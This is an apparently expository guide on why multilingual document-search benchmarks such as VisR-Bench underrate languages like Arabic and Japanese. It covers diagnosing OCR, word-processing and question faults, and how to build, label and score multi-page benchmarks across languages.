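Chen and colleagues described Arabic, Finnish and Vietnamese as low-resource languages that the models had not learned well. They also suggested Arabic's rich morphology, complex script, syntax and right-to-left reading order as possible causes of its low scores. The remedies they proposed, such as pretraining on Arabic and better tokenisation, all concern the models. They tested one remedy by training ColQwen2 with and without 210,000 extra multilingual question-answer pairs. The extra data raised the model's top-5 accuracy from 71.1% to 76.8% in Croatian, but only from 26.7% to 28.1% in Arabic.

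### Two clues in the original results

Five pages picked at random from an 18-page document will include the right one 28% of the time, so ColQwen2's top-5 accuracy of 27.2% in Arabic may be close to guessing, depending on how long the Arabic documents are. Chen and colleagues show the lengths for each language only in a chart, but the scores of CLIP, a model made for ordinary photographs, allow a rough estimate. CLIP's top-5 accuracy was 18.9% in Arabic and 44.9% in Japanese. If it was guessing in both languages, the Arabic documents average about 26 pages and the Japanese ones about 11. BM25's 21.5% in Arabic would then be barely better than chance. A harder language should lower a score but not reduce it to near chance, so a result this low suggests that part of the system failed.

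Both text methods have also done well at Arabic search in other tests. BGE-M3 was joint first in Arabic on MIRACL, and BM25 came first on Hakari-Bench's *NanoMLDR / ar*, which has 150 Arabic questions and 4,766 long documents, mostly encyclopedia-style articles. Neither test starts from PDFs, so the problem is more likely to be in the text VisR-Bench gave these methods, or in its questions, than in the methods themselves.

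### Changing only the text

In March 2026, *Retrieval or Representation?* tested the first of these suspicions. The researchers kept BM25 and the questions the same but changed how they obtained the text. Besides Adobe's parser, they tried EasyOCR, Mistral OCR 3, and Ministral 3B, a small vision-language model that they asked to write out each page in Markdown. They also tried stemming, lemmatisation, Arabic morphological analysis, and word segmentation for Japanese and Vietnamese.

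With the best set-up for each language, BM25's average rose from 73.9% to 82.8%, which is 1.6 points below ColQwen2. Vietnamese reached 83.7%, 19 points above ColQwen2. The next table shows the two changes separately. "Better OCR" means the OCR model from the best set-up for that language.

| Language | Adobe text, plain words | Word processing only | Better OCR only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
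| Arabic | 20.7 | 22.6 | 37.9 | 47.2 |
| Japanese | 39.4 | 80.6 | 39.8 | 85.5 |
| Vietnamese | 73.2 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 83.5 |
| Finnish | 70.3 | 73.6 | 75.1 | 80.3 |
| Croatian | 72.9 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 77.4 |
| Slovenian | 81.8 | 84.1 | 82.9 | 85.9 |
| Czech | 89.3 | 92.2 | 89.7 | 93.3 |

The researchers distinguish languages limited mainly by OCR (Arabic, Japanese and Vietnamese) from languages limited mainly by word processing (Czech, Slovenian and Croatian). Vietnamese fits its group well, since a better OCR model added over 10 points and segmentation added nothing. Czech also fits, because most of its improvement came from lemmatisation, but in Croatian better OCR and better word processing helped about equally.

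Japanese seems to be in the wrong group. Changing only the OCR model added 0.5 points, while adding only segmentation added 41. Without segmentation, Japanese scored between 39.4% and 39.8% with all four OCR models, probably because most questions matched no word in the index and the ranking was close to arbitrary. The group's label makes more sense as a warning about bad parsers. With segmentation, Japanese scored 85.5% with Ministral 3B and 43.4% with EasyOCR, so a poor OCR model could have ruined the search. But Adobe's Japanese text was good enough, and the word splitting had failed. Indexing single characters, which needs no dictionary, reached 84.0% with the best OCR model, almost as good as a proper segmenter.

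In Arabic, better text extraction and morphological analysis each helped more when combined with the other. Morphological analysis added 9.3 points with text from Mistral OCR 3 but only 1.9 points with Adobe's text, because software can't strip a prefix from a word whose letters are scrambled. A tester who had tried morphological analysis only on Adobe's text would have concluded that Arabic word forms hardly mattered.

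Better transcription and better word processing help about equally in the paper's multilingual results, which don't quite support its conclusion that better transcription alone recovers most of the gap. Calculated from the paper's scores, the average rises by 4.0 points with the best OCR model for each language and no word processing, by 3.9 with the best word processing on Adobe's text, and by 8.9 with both. Arabic and Japanese account for more than half of the combined gain, and the other 13 languages gained 4.7 points on average.

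### How far to trust the gains

The researchers chose each language's set-up by its top-5 accuracy, then reported results on the same questions. They had eight set-ups to choose from for Arabic and twelve for Japanese. The best of several noisy scores is usually a little too high, so some of the 2.2-point gain in Dutch may be luck, but the gains of 26 and 46 points are too large for luck to explain.

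"Better OCR" can mean reading a script more accurately or capturing more of what is in figures. Adobe's parser often records a chart as only a file name, while Mistral OCR 3 and Ministral 3B write out or describe its contents. On English questions about figures, switching from Adobe to Ministral 3B raised BM25's score from 46.1% to 77.2%. Part of the gain in other languages may therefore come from capturing text inside pictures rather than from reading the script better.

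The study also doesn't show that BM25 is now better than embedding models in these languages, because BGE-M3's multilingual scores are still the original ones, based on Adobe's text. On the English part of the benchmark, where the researchers reran BGE-M3 with Ministral 3B's text, its score rose from 74.0% to 85.6%, so it would probably improve in Arabic too.

### What is still unexplained in Arabic

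Arabic scores 47.2%, still 30 points below Croatian, the next lowest language. Visual retrievers, which process the page without a parser, also failed. The best of them, GME, scored 35.7%.

Poor reading of Arabic script explains some of this. ColQwen2 also did worse in Arabic than in English on MIRACL-VISION, but it was far from a total failure there, whereas on VisR-Bench it may have been close to guessing.

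Document length could explain more of the gap between languages. According to the reanalysis, page counts differ by language. Long documents lower the score of every method, including visual ones, so better OCR would not remove this effect. Comparing only documents of similar length would show how much length matters.

The questions may also be faulty, though no source confirms this. *PDF Extract API Language Support* (2021), a thread on Adobe's user forum, quotes documentation that describes the parser as optimised for English, with good results expected in other languages written in Latin letters. Users there report wrong characters in Hebrew, Bengali and Korean. In *Issue with Arabic Text Extraction Using PDF-Extract API* (2025), a user posted a short list of Arabic names and the parser's output. The last letter of the surname منصور (Mansour) had moved to a line of its own, and elsewhere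 two names had run together. If GPT-4o received text like this, it may have asked about names that don't appear on the page, which would lower every search system's score.

Two facts count against the idea that most Arabic questions are bad. Better text more than doubled BM25's score, so many questions must match real Arabic words. GPT-4o answered 75% of the Arabic questions correctly when given the whole document, close to its average of 77% over the 15 languages. Some of the questions it answered correctly may still have been damaged, since a language model can often work out a misspelt name that BM25 can't match. GPT-4o's prompt also mentions image content, which may have helped it avoid some of the parser's errors.

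The forum output stores Arabic letters as codes for their joined shapes, which is another possible source of error. If the Arabic text in VisR-Bench has the same codes and nobody applied NFKC normalisation, BM25 would miss words that the parser had read correctly. The reanalysis describes its baseline as using only lowercasing and a standard tokeniser, so normalisation might have recovered some of the points it credits to better OCR.

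An Arabic speaker could settle the matter of the questions by comparing 50 of them with their evidence pages.

### Separating search from answering

Chen and colleagues also tested answers by giving GPT-4o either the whole document or one retrieved page, then having a GPT model judge whether each answer agreed with the reference. GPT-4o is now old, so its scores mean little today, but comparing the two setups is still a good way to find the failing stage.

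| Language | Whole document | Retrieved page |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| German | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Japanese | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Arabic | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Average of 15 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

In Arabic, relying on search lowered the score by 36 points, so buying a better answering model would have been the wrong fix. In Japanese, half the answers were wrong whether the model was given the whole document or one page, which suggests the fault is in the answering model, the questions or the reference answers.

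German scored higher with one page than with the whole document. Irrelevant pages may distract the model, so the whole-document score isn't a strict upper limit. The samples may also be small. The paper doesn't give their size, but GPT-4o's scores of exactly 1.00 in Slovenian and Danish with the whole document could be a sign of it.

The Arabic figure of 0.39 also needs care. ColPali, which chose the page for the other answering models in the test, ranked the marked evidence page first for only 14.3% of Arabic questions. If GPT-4o received the same pages and the questions were a fair sample, it answered about a quarter of the Arabic questions correctly without the marked page. The same fact may appear on another page, GPT-4o may have known it already, or the judge may have been lenient. Asking the questions without any documents would show how many the model can already answer. Amiraz and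 colleagues ran this check for their Arabic and English collections.

### Replacing one stage at a time

Testers can begin by counting how many questions fail at each stage. Amiraz and colleagues recorded the share of questions for which the search returned the evidence in its top 20 results, the share of those for which the reranker kept it in the top five, and the share of those that the model answered correctly. If the three figures for Thai were 60%, 90% and 85%, about 46% of questions would pass all three stages, and most of the failures would happen in the search.

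This count doesn't show why the search missed the page. BM25 would be blamed equally in Vietnamese, where the fault was bad text, and in Japanese, where it was bad word splitting. To tell these causes apart, testers have to replace one stage with a perfect or better version, leave the rest unchanged and record the gain.

1. **Calculate the guessing score.** For each question, divide k by the number of pages the system searches, cap the result at 1, and average over the questions. This matters when the system searches inside one document. In a collection of thousands of pages, the guessing score is close to zero.
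2. **Check the questions.** Ask a speaker to read 50 of them beside their evidence pages and mark garbled words, wrong pages, and answers that also appear elsewhere. Correct or remove the bad ones before changing the system.
3. **Replace the search.** Run the answering model with no documents, with the retrieved pages and with the marked evidence page. If it still fails with the evidence page, try a stronger model or ask a speaker to answer from the same page.
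4. **Replace the parser's text.** Transcribe every page of a few documents by hand, including the words inside figures. Transcribing only the evidence pages would make them stand out among badly read ones and exaggerate the gain.
5. **Replace the word processing**, on both the old text and the new. This takes four runs, and the Arabic results show why all four are necessary.
6. **Try a different kind of search.** If a visual retriever succeeds where BM25 and an embedding model fail, the text is probably at fault. If all three fail, look again at the questions and the document lengths.
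7. **Repeat the runs in a language that works.** A gain of 10 points in both Thai and English is a general improvement and doesn't explain why Thai is behind.

Testers who compare many set-ups should choose the best one on half of the questions and report its score on the other half.

The invented results below are for a Thai collection, with top-5 accuracy in per cent.

| | Current word splitting | Better segmenter |
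|---|---|---|
| Current parser | 41 | 68 |
| Perfect transcription | 44 | 83 |

The segmenter should come first because it adds 27 points on its own. A perfect transcription adds only 3 points now but would add 15 once the segmenter is in place, so the parser is worth improving next. No real parser is perfect, so a new one could add at most 15 points. The last 17 points have other causes, so the team should check the search method, the chunks and the remaining questions.

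## Building a multi-page benchmark: choosing documents and writing questions

Replacing one stage of a system at a time shows which stage is at fault only if the test questions are sound. Few published test sets have human-written questions about long documents in non-Latin scripts, so a team that needs Arabic, Hindi or Thai will probably have to build its own. It should choose the languages first, then choose the documents, and then write the questions.

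### Choosing the languages

A multi-page benchmark needs two lists, one of the languages people will ask in and one of the languages the documents are in. If the budget can't cover them all, the ones to keep are those with the most users and those where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

Languages that differ in script, writing direction and word structure are good choices for the remaining places, because these features affect different stages of the system. Testing Spanish, Portuguese and Italian would mostly repeat the same measurement. Turkish uses the Latin alphabet but forms words with long chains of suffixes, so a low Turkish score is a reason to check word processing. Hindi has spaces between words but uses a different script, so a low Hindi score is a reason to check the parser and the PDF text layer first. English belongs in the set as a baseline, even if few employees need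 it.

Benchmark builders should fix the number of questions per language before collecting anything. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected native questions about photographs and document images in nine languages for *MTVQA*, but their test set has 1,048 questions in German and only 231 in Thai, so the Thai scores are much less certain than the German ones.

### Collecting comparable documents

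A comparison between languages means little if the documents are of different kinds. In *ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé et al., 2026), the best retriever scored 69.1 (nDCG@10 × 100) on English financial documents with English questions and 48.2 on French ones with French questions. But the English collection contains annual reports from US financial institutions, while the French collection contains annual reports from luxury companies such as Hermès and LVMH. Within English alone, the same model's scores ranged from 52.9 to 78.6 depending on the subject, so we can't tell how much of the 21-point gap is due to language.

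The remedy is to fill in the same grid for every language, with the same document types, spread of lengths and share of scans. Matching the average length isn't enough, because a few very long documents can distort it. In MMLongBench-Doc, an English set from 2024, the average length is 47.5 pages but the median is 28.

Scans need their own row in the grid. Shen and colleagues found that one retriever had a top-5 accuracy of 90.5% on single-step questions about PDFs and 80.8% on those about scanned documents. Where real scans are scarce, a team can print digital pages and photograph them, as *MDPBench* did. The team can then take the correct transcription from the digital original, if its text layer is sound.

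Licences matter if the team wants to publish the benchmark or share it with a supplier. Loison and colleagues used openly licensed documents from governments, schools and companies. They acknowledge that this leaves out emails, support tickets and handwritten notes, which many organisations search every day. Internal documents fill that gap, but someone has to remove personal data before outside annotators see them.

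Using public documents also risks contamination, because a model may have learned the answers in training. Loison and colleagues put their questions to six language models without the documents. For 48.6% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. The share was 86.5% for computer science and 30.0% for French finance.

A team can remove questions that a model can answer without the documents, or keep and label them. Ma, Zang and colleagues removed 94 questions from *MMLONGBENCH-DOC* that GPT-4o could answer this way. In a multilingual benchmark, removal would probably distort the comparison between languages, because models tend to know more in English. The team would delete more English questions and leave a harder English set. Labelling the questions and reporting results for both groups, as Loison and colleagues do, avoids this. Using recent or internal documents reduces the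 number of such questions.

### Parallel documents, native documents, or both

Parallel documents are versions of the same text in several languages. A question then has the same evidence in Thai and in English, so a lower Thai score can't come from harder content. Parallel documents also allow measurements that native documents don't. For example, *MLAIRE* defines a Language Preference Rate, which is the share of questions for which the version of a passage in the question's language scores higher than every other version.

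The drawback is that all but one of the versions are translations, which keep the original's order and often its phrasing. Machine translation also tends to be worse for some of the languages where the test needs it most. When Goworek and colleagues compared translation systems, quality estimates were consistently good for Spanish and French but substantially lower for Arabic, Japanese and Chinese. The researchers think some of the difference comes from the quality measures. Even so, a low score on machine-translated Arabic documents could be due to poor translation rather than the system being tested.

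Native documents have the fonts, forms, abbreviations and bad scans that the system will have to process. They work better for deciding whether a system is good enough in Thai, but they don't reliably show how much worse it is in Thai than in English.

A mixed design can answer both questions. Besides their shared set of parallel page images, Kolavi and Jain built a separate set for each language with about 1,000 documents and 200 questions. A team could copy that structure, using human translations in the shared part and native documents in the others. If Thai then matches English on the parallel documents but scores 20 points lower on the native ones, the cause is more likely to be scans, layout or vocabulary than the language model's ability to process Thai.

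### What translation does to questions

Translating a set of English questions is the cheapest way to cover many languages. According to *MultiLoKo* (2025), which covers 31 languages, every model scored lower on average with machine-translated questions than with human-translated ones. The ranking of models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.97), but the ranking of languages by difficulty changed more (0.88). Machine translation is therefore tolerable for choosing between models but riskier for deciding which language needs work.

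It is hard to predict how much translating a benchmark will change a model's scores. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), researchers translated four English benchmarks into Spanish and back. An English model's scores fell by up to 3.7 points on three and rose by up to 1.3 on the fourth.

Discarding bad translations can skew a benchmark toward some languages. *MMed-Bench-IR* (2026), a medical search benchmark in six languages, graded 2,040 translated queries, and 492 passed without reservation. Multilingual-E5-large led BGE-M3 by 0.868 to 0.843 on those 492, but BGE-M3 led by 0.769 to 0.755 on the full set. The 492 are mostly in languages with Latin script, so the strict filter had removed most of the Japanese, Chinese and Russian queries along with the errors.

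Translated questions also reflect what English speakers would ask. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared translated versions of MMLU, an English knowledge test, with native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. It ranked 29 models on each and used Kendall's τ to compare the rankings. τ is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.89 where the tests shared school-curriculum content and 0.51 for facts about Sweden, where about three quarters of the pairs came out in the same order.

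Strong models do well on most tests, so some agreement between translated and native scores is automatic. The researchers therefore checked whether the translated score still helped to predict the native one after accounting for each model's size and language proficiency. It clearly helped in four of seven comparisons, was marginal in two, and didn't help on the test of Swedish facts. That test was the only one with open-ended answers, so the format may explain part of the result. In document search the answer is on the page, so local knowledge should matter less, but translated questions still reflect what people elsewhere chose to ask.

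Translating questions about documents adds a difficulty that Tang and colleagues call visual-textual misalignment, because translation software changes the question but not the words printed on the page. A user asking about a Thai form may also choose a different word from the one on it, but a translator may choose one that no Thai speaker would use.

### Machine-written questions favour some search methods

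Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested a chatbot for a Warsaw university faculty with questions that Google's Gemini Notebook generated from the documents and with questions that 89 students said they had recently needed answered. The accuracy figures for the students' questions cover only the 165 that could be answered from a page in the collection.

| | Machine-written | From students |
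|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length in words | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Questions that no single page answers | 0% | 49% |
| Different source pages | 165 | 53 |
| Top-5 accuracy, embedding search | 84.9% | 54.5% |
| Top-5 accuracy, embedding search with BM25 | 89.6% | 52.7% |
| Top-5 accuracy, always returning the five most requested pages | 23.3% | 54.5% |

Adding BM25 raised accuracy by almost 5 points on the machine-written questions, because long questions contain many words for it to match. It didn't help with students' short questions, such as "Session end date?", and it made each search take 1.7 times as long. A team that relied on the machine-written questions would have chosen the slower system with no benefit to students.

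Real questions can cause problems too, as the last row shows. A quarter of the answerable ones were about the academic calendar, so a fixed list of five pages did as well as the search engine. Teams should cap the number of questions per page, or the benchmark will hardly test search.

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) is more favourable to machine-written questions. It found that on four datasets these questions ranked retrieval settings much as human-written ones did, but did not rank answering models reliably. The settings differed only in how many chunks the search returned and whether it dropped weak matches. Every run used the same embedding model, so the study doesn't show whether machine-written questions can be used to choose between embedding models.

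In *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025) compared machine-written and human queries at TREC, the US standards institute's search competition. After people had picked out the usable queries, the competing systems ranked similarly on both kinds (τ = 0.85), and the researchers saw no clear sign that queries written by GPT-4 favoured systems using GPT-4. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same competition in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* and did see such a bias, along with higher scores overall. The set contains only 31 machine-written queries, so neither conclusion is firm.

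None of these studies compared languages. A model that writes stilted Thai would add another bias, and a model that works from badly extracted text may write questions about words that aren't on the page. The Arabic questions in VisR-Bench may also have this second problem.

### How Loison and colleagues built ViDoRe V3

ViDoRe V3 has the most careful published method for multi-page questions. It contains 3,099 questions about 26,000 pages in ten collections, seven in English and three in French.

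1. **Summaries.** Software extracted the text and described the images. A language model, Qwen3-235B, summarised each section. It also wrote summaries combining two or three sections on related subjects, so that some questions would need evidence from several places.
2. **Three sources of questions.** Some human writers saw a page. Others saw only a summary, so they couldn't copy the page's wording or know exactly what it said. Qwen3-235B also wrote questions from summaries, then discarded weak ones and rephrased half of the rest.
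3. **Types and formats.** Each human writer produced one question of an assigned type and one of their own choice. There are seven types, and a query can be a question, a set of keywords or an instruction.
4. **Pre-filtering.** A vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, looked at the pages and flagged those that seemed relevant to each question. The team dropped any question with more than 30 flagged pages.
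5. **Human judgement.** One to three annotators rated each flagged page, drew boxes around the evidence and wrote an answer. A reviewer checked the work, and the vision model merged the answers into one.
6. **Translation and release.** Qwen3-235B translated the questions so that each exists in six Western European languages. The team published eight collections and kept two private, so that developers can't tune their models to them.

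The 76 annotators had degrees and work experience in the subject and native-level command of the language, and 13 senior annotators checked quality. The project took 12,000 hours, or about 3.9 hours per question. By contrast, Tang and colleagues spent about $60,000 annotating 28,607 questions, or roughly $2 each. Their annotators wrote each question about a single image, while annotators for a search benchmark must find every page in a collection that answers the question.

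The next table gives the best retriever's nDCG@10 for each type and source of question.

| Type | What it asks for | Model, from summary | Person, from summary | Person, from page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | Yes or no | 0.615 | 0.692 | 0.801 |
| Numerical | A figure, often calculated | 0.592 | 0.659 | 0.732 |
| Extractive | One specific fact | 0.568 | 0.623 | 0.743 |
| Compare-contrast | Differences between things | 0.573 | 0.514 | 0.743 |
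| Enumerative | A complete list | 0.449 | 0.559 | 0.697 |
| Open-ended | An explanation | 0.447 | 0.459 | 0.657 |
| Multi-hop | Facts combined from several places | 0.398 | 0.378 | 0.688 |
| Average | | 0.521 | 0.565 | 0.726 |

Letting people see the page raised the score by 0.161, while replacing the model with a person changed it by only 0.044, so what question writers see seems to matter more than whether they are human. Some of the 0.161 gap may come from the number of relevant pages, since many summaries covered several sections and scores fell as that number rose. Even so, writers who see the page are likely to make search look easier than it is.

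### What to change for Arabic or Thai

The method depends on models at nearly every step, and the pre-filter is the riskiest because annotators never see the relevant pages it misses. The benchmark then penalises any retriever that finds those pages.

Loison and colleagues chose a filter that misses few relevant pages. On 697 question-page pairs from an earlier benchmark, it caught 98% of the relevant pages, but only 32% of the pages it flagged were relevant. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 78% of the relevant pages, but 81% of the pages it flagged were relevant. The test pages came from the English and French series, so the 98% may not hold in Thai. In Tang and colleagues' test of nine languages, Qwen2.5-VL, the filter's model family, ranked second among the models, but the top model scored only 32.2, against 79.7 for people. The filter still needs testing in other languages, although spotting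 a relevant page is easier than answering a question about it and newer models read better.

Suppose a question has three relevant pages and the filter misses pages independently of one another. All three pages reach the annotators 94% of the time when the filter catches 98% of relevant pages, but only 42% of the time when it catches 75%. If the filter flags too many Thai pages, the 30-page rule throws away good questions.

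For Arabic or Thai, a team should therefore make these changes:

- Have speakers read every page of a few documents and mark the relevant ones for some test questions, until they have about 100 relevant pages. If the filter catches fewer than 95% of them, try a newer model, add a second filter that works on corrected text, or have people read the documents in full.
- Have a speaker correct the summaries against the pages, or write them, since a bad transcription would spoil every question that follows.
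- Let speakers phrase the questions in each language and merge the answers.
- Keep a private set in every language. Both of ViDoRe V3's private collections are in English, so they can't reveal whether a developer has tuned a model to the French ones.

### Questions that need several pages, and questions with no answer

Ma and colleagues grouped the 1,082 questions in MMLongBench-Doc by how many pages of evidence they require. Of these, 494 (45.7%) need one page, 365 (33.7%) need several, and 223 (20.6%) have no answer in the document. The benchmark is in English and its model scores are out of date, but the categories work in any language.

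Benchmark builders have to check that a question written to need several pages can't be answered with fewer. One question in Shen and colleagues' Double-Bench asks which disease a certain organisation works to prevent. It identifies the organisation by a public campaign in 1980, and adds that the disease blinds children who lack vitamin A. A model named the disease from the vitamin clue without finding the organisation. Ma and colleagues reviewed 425 questions from older datasets for shortcuts and other faults, then removed 46% and revised 32%. A simple check is to give a speaker of the language each evidence page alone and see whether any one page is enough to answer the question.

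A question with no answer tests whether the system reports that it found nothing. Shen and colleagues found that two of the document systems they tested, MDocAgent and ViDoRAG, tried to answer nearly every question even when the search had missed the evidence. Ma and colleagues only had to check that one document lacked the answer. For a search system, the whole collection must lack it, which is harder to establish. Real users supply good examples, since nearly half of the students' questions in Warsaw needed personal details or live data, or were too vague to match one page. Writers can add near misses, such as a question about the 2025 travel allowance when the collection has only the 2023 and 2024 rules. Every language should have the same share of unanswerable questions, because a system that correctly declines to answer in English may not do so in Thai.

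### Two recent designs compared

Double-Bench and DocVQA 2026 show the benefits and drawbacks of having a model write the questions. DocVQA 2026 is the dataset for the competition described in *ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains* (Llabrés, Serra Ortega et al., 2026).

| | Double-Bench | DocVQA 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 5,168 | 240 (80 for development, 160 for the test) |
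| Writers | GPT-4o, with human checks | People |
| Task | Search 72,880 pages, then answer | Answer questions about a given document |
| Scores by | Language, document type, number of steps | Eight kinds of document, including maps and comics |
| Questions with no answer | Not a category | 6.25% of the development set |
| Marking | LLM judge | Fixed matching rules |
| Test answers | Public | Hidden on a server |

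For Double-Bench, GPT-4o wrote each question from part of a page. Two embedding models, ColQwen and Qwen3-Embedding, each fetched ten candidate pages, and a vision model checked which of them contained the answer. If more than five did, the vision model added a detail to make the question more specific, and the cycle repeated.

ColQwen and Qwen3-Embedding later came first and second of the nine models tested, with top-5 accuracy of 79.5% and 77.6%, while the next best scored 72.5%. Both had helped to shape the questions, which may have favoured them, though they may also be the best models. A separate search through every page of the question's own document limits this bias, but an answer in another document that neither model retrieved would stay unmarked. A team should collect candidates with several search methods, including some that it doesn't plan to compare.

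Human checking was also limited for six languages. Six people did it, five of whom co-wrote the paper, whereas Tang and colleagues had three native speakers per language write questions and two others correct them.

DocVQA 2026 has clear answers that are hard to leak, but it has only 20 test questions for each kind of document, so one answer changes the score for that kind by 5 points. The best system scored 60.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own scored 37.5%. The best systems now score about 98% on the original DocVQA, from 2020, so a team should expect to replace its easiest questions every year or two.

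### A worked design for five languages

Suppose a manufacturer has offices in Britain, Turkey, Egypt, India and Thailand. Its English documents are the baseline. The Turkish documents test how a system handles suffixes, the Arabic ones test right-to-left text and attached words, the Hindi ones test a script with vowel signs, and the Thai ones test text without spaces.

| | Per language | All five |
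|---|---|---|
| Native documents, averaging 25 pages | 40 (1,000 pages) | 200 (5,000 pages) |
| Parallel documents, averaging 20 pages | 10 (200 pages) | 50 versions (1,000 pages) |
| Employees' questions with an answer | 80 | 400 |
| Written questions that need several pages | 40 | 200 |
| Questions with no answer | 30 | 150 |
| Parallel questions | 50 | 250 versions |
| Total questions | 200 | 1,000 |

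The 40 native documents in each language are ten contracts, ten staff policies, ten technical manuals and ten reports. Three of each type are scans or photographs. The team holds back two documents of each type, with their questions, as a private set.

Each office supplies two of the ten parallel documents. The manufacturer should use documents that it already publishes in all five languages, because otherwise it would have to commission translations of 800 pages, or about 232,000 words at Double-Bench's average of 290 words a page.

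The Warsaw students averaged 3.6 questions each, so about 45 employees per office should supply 160. If the collection answers half of these, that covers the 80 in the table, and the clearest of the rest become the questions with no answer. Writers who see only summaries write the 40 questions whose answers draw on several pages. For the parallel set, each office writes ten questions, and speakers of the other four languages rephrase them in their own languages.

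The hours below are estimates.

| Task | Hours per language |
|---|---|
| Collect and check 50 documents | 25 |
| Write or correct summaries of the native documents | 20 |
| Collect and sort employees' questions | 15 |
| Write the several-page questions | 20 |
| Write ten parallel questions and rephrase 40 | 10 |
| Find the evidence and write answers for 150 native questions, at one hour each | 150 |
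| Have a second reader check them, at half an hour each | 75 |
| Do the same for the parallel questions, at half an hour each in total | 25 |
| Training, a pilot and settling disagreements | 40 |
| Total | 380 |

Five languages take 1,900 hours, or about three weeks' work for three people in each office. At the $20 to $40 an hour that Tang and colleagues report for senior language specialists, this would cost $38,000 to $76,000. At ViDoRe V3's rate of 3.9 hours per question, the 800 distinct questions would take about 3,100 hours. The plan needs fewer hours because its annotators draw no boxes and search only 1,200 pages per language, but the pilot should show which estimate is closer.

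A collection of 1,200 pages is also easier to search than a real archive. Once the labels are ready, the team can add the office's other documents to the index and have speakers check any new page that ranks highly. If money runs short, the team should drop a language rather than halve the questions in all five.

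## Building a multi-page benchmark: labels, scoring and sample size

Once the questions exist, people have to mark the pages that answer each one, and the team has to choose how to score answers and how many questions each language needs. These steps are harder in a language that few models handle well, and a mistake in any of them can look like a weakness of the system under test.

### Why some relevant pages never get a label

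ViDoRe V3 has 3,099 questions and about 26,000 pages, or some 80 million question-page pairs. At ten seconds a pair, checking them all would take over 220,000 hours of human work, while the whole project took 12,000 hours. Even the five-language design in the previous section has 180,000 pairs per language for its native questions, which would take about 500 hours to check. Checking a random sample doesn't help. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of a search competition on COVID-19 research, notes that relevant documents are so rare that a random sample within budget would probably contain none.

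The usual solution is pooling, in which people judge only the merged top results of several search systems for each question. For one group of its questions, *NeuCLIRBench* pooled the top 25 documents from each baseline system and the top 50 from each other system. Assessors read each document in its original language, so a question with documents in three languages had three assessors.

Most search measures treat a page without a label as irrelevant. If pages A and B both answer a Thai question but the pooled systems found only A, then only A has a label, and these measures treat B as irrelevant.

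| System | Its ranking | nDCG@10 with the incomplete labels | nDCG@10 with complete labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, in the pool | A first, B missing | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| New system, not in the pool | B first, A second | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The incomplete labels reverse the order of the two systems.

This is most likely to happen in poorly served languages, because a pool needs systems that make different mistakes and these languages have few systems to choose from. *Establishing a Foundation for Tetun Ad-Hoc Text Retrieval* (2024) built a test collection for Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste that had few search models. Its pool came from BM25 and one other method based on shared words, so assessors were unlikely to see a relevant document that used different words from the question. *EveTAR* (2017) described the same shortage of varied search systems for Arabic, though multilingual embedding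 models have since reduced it.

Incomplete labels can still give fair results. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) found that TREC-8, an English collection from the 1990s, scored new neural systems fairly even though none of them had contributed to its pool. But TREC-8's pool drew on systems from many research teams, and most languages have never had a competition like it.

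A team can miss fewer relevant pages by pooling results from BM25, a single-vector model, a multi-vector model and a visual retriever, then adding pages that speakers of the language find with their own searches. It can test the pool by deleting the labels that only one system contributed and rescoring that system. If the score drops sharply, a new system would probably also score too low. For every later system, the team should report the share of its top ten pages that have a label and ask speakers to judge the rest.

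*Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?* (2024) proposes using a language model to supply missing relevance labels. This is riskier in languages the model reads poorly, so speakers of those languages should check a sample of its labels first.

### Measuring whether annotators agree

When two people label the same pages, some of their agreement is luck. Agreement statistics therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

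agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The statistics differ in how they estimate the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa assumes that annotators guess each label as often as they use it. If two annotators each call 90% of pages relevant, the expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Gwet's AC1 assumes that annotators guess only on hard cases, and that there are few of these when nearly all pages belong to one category. Its expected agreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

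In the invented cases below, two annotators label 100 pages and agree on 90 of them. The 10 disagreements split evenly.

| Both say relevant | Both say irrelevant | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

In ViDoRe V3, a vision model had already removed most irrelevant pages, so annotators saw mainly relevant ones, as in the second row. Loison and colleagues therefore preferred Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses on a graded scale. AC2 was 0.760, while Krippendorff's alpha, which estimates chance agreement in much the same way as kappa, was only 0.469 on the same labels.

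Their choice is reasonable, but in the last row of the table, AC1 is 0.89 even though the annotators never agree that a page is irrelevant. A high AC2 on pre-filtered pages therefore doesn't show that people can reject a bad page. Teams should include some clearly irrelevant pages among those the annotators label, and publish both statistics with the raw counts.

An overall agreement figure can also hide a problem in one collection. In ViDoRe V3, AC2 was 0.334 and alpha 0.213 for the French physics lectures, while AC2 was above 0.7 in every other public collection. When both statistics are that low, the annotators really do disagree, and small differences between search systems on those questions are weak evidence that one system is better.

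Annotators also drew boxes around the evidence on each page. The overlap between two people's boxes, measured as the shared area divided by the total area they cover, averaged 0.50, which is the overlap when one person marks a whole table and the other marks half of it. Loison and colleagues found that people usually agreed on the content but included different amounts of the surroundings. A system whose boxes overlap with a person's by 0.50 therefore does about as well as another person would.

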